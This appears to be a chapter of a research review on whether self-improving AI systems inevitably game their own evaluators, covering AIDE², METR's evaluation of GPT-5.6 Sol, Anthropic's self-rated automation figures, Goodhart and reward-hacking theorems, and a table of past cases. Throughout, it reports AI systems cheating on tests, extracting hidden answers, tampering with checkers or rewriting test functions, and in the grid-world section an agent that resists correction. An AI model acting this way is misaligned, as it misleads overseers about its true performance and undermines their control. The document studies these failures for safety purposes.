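In September 2026 Weco AI reported a self-improving system whose versions gamed evaluations less as they improved. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which rewrites a version of the AIDE agent that picked the table of stored answers in SpecBench. An outer loop proposes a change to the agent's code, runs the new version on a set of research tasks, and keeps it if it does better. In eight days the loop proposed 99 changes and accepted seven.

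The agent and the outer loop use different scores. While working on a task, the agent sees only a public score. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores, and the outer loop keeps a new version only if its grade beats the best so far. Each version has the same dollar budget, so it cannot win by spending more.

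Fitting solutions to the public score therefore doesn't help an agent get selected unless those solutions also work on the private data. About a quarter of the versions the outer loop tested and rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so a loop that selected by that score could have accepted them.

Some of the rise in the private grade, from 0.703 to 0.778, may still be luck, because the outer loop receives the grade of every earlier version and picks the best of many noisy results. Tests on other benchmarks show that luck does not explain all of the rise. On ALE-Bench, for example, the final agent scored 1,790, compared with 1,536 for the starting agent and 1,511 for one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

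One change in the final agent affected the private scoring. The scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair seems sensible, but it could raise the grade without improving the solutions. It also suggests that the private scoring was less isolated from the agent's code than the design implies.

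The researchers measured gaming on KernelBench, which had played no part in selection. They tested kernels in isolation and then inside three kinds of network, for a total of 38 kernel-network pairs. A pair counted as gaming if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up. The rates are not comparable with the earlier study's 73.8 per cent, because the criterion was different and the agents used another model and only 20 steps.

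The percentages below are from the paper. The counts and intervals follow from them, treating the 38 pairs as independent.

| Agent | Gaming rate | Pairs out of 38 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 | 40–70% |
| Best agent after 47 steps | 39% | 15 | 26–55% |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 32% | 12 | 19–47% |
| Agent designed by people | 39% | 15 | 26–55% |

The starting and final agents attempted the same 38 pairs of kernel and network, so the strength of the evidence for the 24-point fall depends on how many pairs improved and how many got worse. With separate sets of tasks, the fall would have an interval of about 2 to 45 points. If nine pairs improved and none got worse, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about once in 250 times. If 15 improved and six got worse, it would do so about once in 13. The same kernel can appear with more than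 one network, which makes the pairs less informative than 38 separate tasks.

The fall along the lineage is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The final agent's advantage over the human-designed one is only three pairs. Even if the two agents differed on no other pairs, all three would favor the same agent by chance one time in four.

A lower rate might also mean that an agent found fewer visible speed-ups, since a kernel can count as gaming only if it is faster in isolation. The number of kernels that passed the 1.02 threshold would show whether this is the case.

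Srikanth and colleagues caution that their rates do not identify which rewrites caused the change. Whenever the final agent asks the model for code, it adds that private data will decide the score and that solutions should generalise. This instruction may have caused the change, as may a check that repeats the request if the model returns almost no code. A penalty meant to avoid lucky high scores can be ruled out, because it never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on their held-out runs.

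The private grade may be responsible, since selecting on hidden results should favour habits that produce solutions that generalise. However, the researchers did not repeat the run with selection on the public score, and they report gaming rates for only one of their three complete runs. A test that needs less compute would be to delete the instruction from the final agent and try the 38 pairs again.

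### One model, three time horizons

Once researchers have found gaming, they still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol was not rewriting itself in this test, but the same scoring problem arises when a system games its evaluation in a self-improvement loop.

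METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
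|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The estimated time horizon can change a lot depending on how researchers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the researchers drop those four tasks, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent, so it is below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, exactly 16 if those tasks are dropped, and above 16 if cheating counts as success.

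None of the three treatments measures how well the model would have done without cheating. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could get different rates from the same model.

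METR still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Companies that rate their own automation

AI companies have begun to publish how much of their own research their models do. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, at which the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

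Claude also did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then studied how staff and models carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

Under this arrangement, the model and its grader could make the same errors, as when a language model marks its own essay. But self-rating is not evidence of gaming, and nobody has shown that the figure rose without a matching rise in automation. The published accounts also don't suggest that Anthropic trains or selects Claude for a high score on the index, so there may be no feedback loop that rewards an inflated rating.

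Ordinary grading errors could still distort the measured share of level-4 work. If exactly 90 per cent of the work is at level 3 or 4, and the grader wrongly promotes one in ten level-3 tasks to level 4, a measured share of 26 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 19 per cent. The low figure for February is evidence against an error that large, provided that the same grader produced it and a fair amount of work was already at level 3. If half the work had been at level 3, this error alone would have produced a measured share of 5 per cent.

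Other measures don't rely on a model's judgement but capture less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the share of code Claude wrote, which doesn't measure the code's quality. Human review had become the bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

No outside check yet covers the index, and METR's two reviews of an Anthropic risk report predate it by several months. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the report, which Anthropic had published in February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, but still criticised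 the use of the survey.

Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its main measures. The evaluators could start by having people rate a random sample of the 15,000 tasks from the same records, without seeing the levels Claude assigned.

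## Is the failure intrinsic to self-judged improvement?

Measured rates of gaming range from under 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, depending on the task and what researchers count as gaming. This range is consistent with two opposing views. One is that a system that judges its own changes will eventually select for its evaluator's errors, and careful engineering only delays this. The other is that every known failure came from a particular weakness in an evaluator, and a better design would have prevented it.

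### How much of a winner's lead is error

The case for an intrinsic failure starts with arithmetic. Let a candidate's measured score *S* be the sum of its true value *V* and an error *E*:

$$S = V + E$$

Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of *S* is then √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.55 above the mean. The real part of that lead follows from a standard result for sums of independent normal variables:

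$$\text{average of } V \text{ given } S \;=\; \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\;S$$

When the true values and the evaluation errors have equal variances, half of the winner's lead is error. The winner's true value averages 1.77, while a perfect evaluator would have found a candidate worth 2.51. The share of error depends on the two variances, not on the number of candidates. If the standard deviation of the true values is only a third that of the errors, nine-tenths of the lead is error. This is plausible late in a run, when most remaining edits make little difference.

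The inflated score can also block later progress. Suppose the loop stores the winner's score of 3.55 and never tests the winner again. A new candidate with a true value of 2.77 is a full unit better than the winner, but the loop rejects it if its score has no error. The loop is more likely to accept candidates with large upward errors of their own.

Even so, the improvement in this example is real, though selection exaggerates its size. The winner is better than the average candidate about 99 times in 100, and searching more candidates raises its average true value, which reaches 2.72 with 10,000 candidates.

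That changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*². The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 12, much larger than the differences in true value, so the winner is usually the candidate with the largest error. Its true value averages only about 0.3. With 10,000 candidates, the largest error is typically about 120 and the winner's true value averages about 0.03, so more search now makes the result worse.

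*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. It considers the average true value of all candidates that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, this average falls back to the average of the whole population. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true value has no upper limit, it grows without bound. Both results assume that error and true value are independent.

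They also looked at two reward models, language models trained to score text. Across tens of thousands of samples, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring text raised the score only from about 0.3 to 2.2. Evaluators that run code can be much further off, as when a kernel that does nothing appears to be 100 times as fast as the original. Scores with a ceiling can't have unlimited errors, but the assumption that error is independent of a program's quality fails for them, because when an exploit earns full marks, the error is largest for the worst program.

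Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and small departures from it can matter. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same model, includes a counterexample in which true values are normally distributed and the error averages zero. The evaluator is noisy for candidates within one standard deviation of the mean and perfectly accurate for all others. Strict enough selection then picks mediocre candidates whose errors inflate their scores, and the gain in true value disappears. Selection would have worked if the evaluator had been equally noisy for all candidates.

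This problem does not require a system to judge itself. An employer who interviews 100 applicants and picks the best one faces it too. But self-judgement can make the errors worse. A program that can edit its evaluator can create errors as large as the scoring scale allows, and mistakes that the system and the evaluator share do not average out over more tests.

### One exploit in eighty rounds

Inheritance turns a rare exploit into a lasting one. Suppose that each round has a 1 per cent chance of producing an exploit that raises the score by more than any honest edit could. The chance of at least one in 80 rounds is

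$$1-(1-0.01)^{80} \approx 0.55$$

and in 300 rounds it is about 95 per cent. The loop keeps the exploit because it has the highest score, and later versions start from it.

If a program did 80 separate jobs with the same 1 per cent risk in each, 0.8 would go wrong on average. If later versions instead inherit the exploit, it affects about 25 of the 80 rounds on average. The discovery rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from inheritance.

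The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody checks for exploits. If an outside check had a 10 per cent chance per round of finding and removing an exploit, the loop would use one in only about 9 per cent of rounds in the long run. Keeping an archive of older versions also helps, because lineages without the exploit survive and can produce new candidates, but choosing the top scorer at the end still selects a version with the exploit. The audit of harness edits fits this pattern, but it did not show that the inherited edits had raised the scores.

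### When a substitute score is safe

The arithmetic leaves open whether a designer could choose a substitute score that is imperfect but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. In their setting, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value *J* is the total reward it earns on average. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

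$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A substitute reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A substitute that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worth less to the owner.

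This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The substitute gives the first an average of 0.1 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include a continuous range of probabilities for every choice, however narrow, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score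 close to the maximum are considered, because they also include a continuous range.

With a finite set of policies, a useful and unhackable substitute usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original theorem by requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. Any two policies lie on a single line, and with only two, a substitute can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or treat them as equal.

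A loop that compares four finished programs chooses from a finite set, so the impossibility result does not apply to it directly. But knowing that a safe substitute exists is little help to a designer who doesn't know which one it is or which programs the model will write next.

The definition is also strict. One misranked pair makes a score hackable, even if no search would find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that hackability does not guarantee hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less demanding standard in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the substitute must correlate with true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if fully optimising it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference. If the first agent in a lineage is the reference, an inflated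 score is acceptable by this standard as long as the final agent is still better than the first.

Some evaluators are simulations, like the one Sims used for his swimming creatures, and their errors are in how the simulated world behaves. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for such errors when the set of policies is large. It also shows that the conditions that guarantee a safe substitute reward in a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe simulation. Approximate safety is still possible for a limited number of steps, which the paper calculates from the simulation's accuracy.

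### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study the step at which a self-improvement loop accepts or rejects a change. They call the procedure that makes this decision a gate. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it never rejects an improvement. They prove that no program that always finishes can be both sound and complete for all possible changes.

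In the proof, the true objective is to output 1 when given the input 0, and the current program outputs 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to their own code. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current one or rejects a real improvement.

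Common variations on the gate do not avoid the problem:

- Searching for any one improvement, instead of judging every candidate, fails for a similar reason, even if the searcher can read the code that generates the proposals.
- A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time would imply a gate that never errs, because a program could work through every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict.
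- Hiding the gate stops the proposer from writing the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists, and the pattern of acceptances and rejections gradually reveals how the gate works.

Moser and colleagues make modest claims for the mathematics. The result on gates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which already rules out a general procedure for deciding such questions about what programs do. It is also a worst-case result, and it no longer holds if the objective includes a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, because the gate can then run every candidate and compare the results. The self-referential candidate fails because it cannot run the whole gate within its own time limit.

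Practical loops use time limits and finite budgets, so another of their results is more relevant to them. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the evaluator counts a task as solved only if the answer arrives in time. The first program gets all ten right, but too slowly. Each update makes one task fast and gives up on another:

| Round | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved, but too slowly | Solved at all (true objective) |
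|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The measured score rises in every round while the true score falls, without any tampering or self-reference. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. The example assumes that a slow answer is worth as much as a fast one. If the designers also want speed, the later programs may be better.

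The theorems allow gates that are sound but not complete, though any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. The Gödel machine is one example, since it accepts only changes that it can prove useful. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person, although the person may judge incorrectly.

These results establish that no automatic evaluator is perfect in general, including one that somebody else runs on a separate computer. This is weaker than showing that systems that judge themselves must fail.

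### Removing the incentive to tamper

The opposing argument is that the known failures happened because the system could edit or see its evaluator, or because the evaluator was incomplete or shared the system's mistakes. If so, designers can address these causes one by one.

Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which an agent would gain nothing by tampering with its reward function. They do not try to keep the agent away from the function, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most barriers.

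Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward settings initially favour rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. Each design leads to different behaviour:

| How the agent chooses its actions | What it does about the settings | What it collects |
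|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes them to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges the future by its present settings, and plans for how a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| Judges the future by its present settings, and ignores the effect of changes on its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor tampers | Diamonds |
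| Tries to learn what the user really wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |
| Predicts the settings that would have resulted from a fixed, safe course of action | Relies on the prediction | Diamonds |

The agent in the second row has no reason to give itself an easier goal, because it would judge the change by its present settings and count it as a loss. It resists correction for the same reason. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent of this general kind will not rewrite its own utility function. The agent in the third row plans as if it would always keep its present settings, so it gains nothing by protecting or changing them.

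These designs depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The third assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the settings themselves. An agent that could win people's cooperation by visibly changing its goals would violate the first assumption. An agent that learns what the user wants may also seek information in unwelcome ways; Everitt and colleagues give the example of forceful interrogation.

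Tampering with the reward function's input needs a different remedy. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of on the camera image. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

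All of this concerns agents that plan, whereas Eurisko's heuristics and the digital organisms had no incentives to remove. A selection loop can apply the same idea by judging each change with the evaluator as it was before the change. If the hypothetical sorting program replaced its checker with one that always returned "correct", the old checker would find no improvement and the loop would reject the edit. But an edit that both speeds up sorting and loosens the checker would pass, and the next round would use the looser checker. So the loop also needs to keep changes to the evaluator separate from changes to the program.

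Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward function, so their designs do not repair an incomplete evaluator.

### What each safeguard leaves

Protecting the code stops the system from editing the evaluator, but only if the protection covers everything the evaluator reads. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that included the markers. Even complete protection doesn't address visible tests, missing checks or shared mistakes.

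Hidden tests make it harder to fit a program to particular answers, but they do not help if they have the same gaps as the visible tests, and they do not remove luck. Srikanth and colleagues selected agents by hidden grades and still found gaming among them on other tasks.

A ground-truth anchor addresses shared mistakes because its answers don't come from the system. It works only where answers exist, which is why the Red Queen Gödel Machine could anchor its paper reviewer but not its writer. Iacob and colleagues also suspect that fixed human labels limit how good an evaluator can become. Such a limit would tempt developers to loosen the anchor just when the system has improved enough to need it.

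None of the three safeguards fixes an incomplete evaluator, because its faults remain whether designers protect it, hide it or base it on true answers to the wrong questions. Designers can reduce the incompleteness only by finding out what the evaluator misses, and the result by Skalse and colleagues suggests that they will rarely eliminate it.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what "self-judged" means. Protected code and ground-truth anchors work by removing features that make an arrangement self-judged. Someone who thinks the failure is intrinsic can reply that this concedes the point, since the cure is to stop the system from judging itself. That reply is fair when the system's own opinion is the only verdict, but weaker when the system rewrites nearly everything about itself and leaves the final verdict to tests it can't change.

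### The cases side by side

The table shows what was scored in the main cases and how much access each system had.

| Case | What was scored | Access to the evaluator | What happened | What exposed or tested it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's H59 | Usefulness of heuristics | Could edit the credit records | Signed other rules' discoveries | Lenat watched it run | One first-hand paragraph |
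| Digital organisms | Reproduction rate in a test | None beyond the test inputs | Stopped copying themselves during the test | Rates rose in the main population | First-hand anecdote |
| GenProg on 105 defects | Tests passed | Could not edit the acceptance scripts' logic, which had gaps | Correct repairs for 2 defects, against 55 reported | Other researchers checked the patches | Strong, with a full count |
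| STOP | Accuracy on a puzzle | Could call the scoring code and read a description | Accuracy of over 1000 per cent | The score was impossible | First-hand, no rate |
| AI Scientist, 2024 | Prediction of the next character | Wrote the code that made the predictions | Leaked later characters | Its developers reported it | First-hand, a few cases |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Speed of kernels | Kernels ran alongside the evaluator | Bypassed the correctness check | Outsiders tested released kernels | Confirmed, but not counted |
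| Darwin Gödel Machine, tool-use run | Absence of invented tool use | Wrote the markers that the checker needed | Removed the markers | Researchers read the lineage | Strong for one agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, main run | SWE-bench tests | Diagnosing model saw the tests; agents did not while solving tasks | Rose from 20 to 50 per cent, largely a real gain | Tests on another benchmark | Good, but one run |
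| GPT-3.5 marking its own essays | Marks out of ten | Same model wrote and judged | Marks rose above human ones | Human markers | Controlled, 23 essays |
| Majority-vote training | Agreement among answers | Its own answers set the verdict | Accuracy rose, then collapsed on hard problems | True answers | Controlled, several models |
| Qwen3-4B on LeetCode | Programming tests | Could overwrite the test function | 79 per cent of answers were hacks | The original tests | Controlled, planted loophole |
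| AIDE² | Hidden grades | Could not see the private data | Gaming on other tasks fell from 55 to 32 per cent | Kernels run in full networks | 38 pairs, developers' own figures |

The failures occurred under every kind of access, including almost none. The organisms could not read or edit anything, but their test was weak because it differed too much from the environment it represented. This is evidence against blaming access alone, though it fits the broader claim that each failure has an identifiable weakness behind it.

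The two most encouraging results in the table came from the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and from AIDE², which both used outside tests for evaluation. This is only moderate evidence for the second view, because the systems also differed in their tasks, models and developers.

Experiments that change only the evaluator are more informative. In the majority-vote study, accuracy collapsed when the model was graded against its own changing majority vote, but not when it was graded against the true answers. Fixing the votes in advance made training much more stable. The worst damage therefore came from the design choice to let the grading change along with the model. Similarly, in the LeetCode experiments, a model trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

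Neither experiment shows that a good design stays safe indefinitely. The runs were short compared with the open-ended improvement that the first view is about, and three runs would be unlikely to reveal a small chance of an exploit in each round.

### Missing successes and missing failures

The table overrepresents failures because people are more likely to write about a program that deletes its test files than about a loop that runs for a month without incident. Researchers do publish successes, but they present them as rising scores and seldom report how hard they looked for gaming when they found none.

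This can make gaming look much more common than it is. Suppose that 1,000 loops run and 50 of them game their evaluation. If 20 of those 50 lead to a published account, and only 10 of the other 950 lead to a report that somebody looked for gaming and found none, two-thirds of the accounts will describe gaming, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because undetected gaming is counted as progress. H59's rating and the AI CUDA Engineer's speed-ups stood out, but a false gain of a few points in a private system would probably go unnoticed. No available figures establish which bias is larger.

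Studies that count every run avoid the first bias, but researchers still choose the tasks. The LeetCode researchers planted their loophole, and Weco AI measured gaming on kernels, where exploits were already well known. GenProg's 105 defects are closer to a neutral sample, because the list existed before anyone checked the repairs for gaming.
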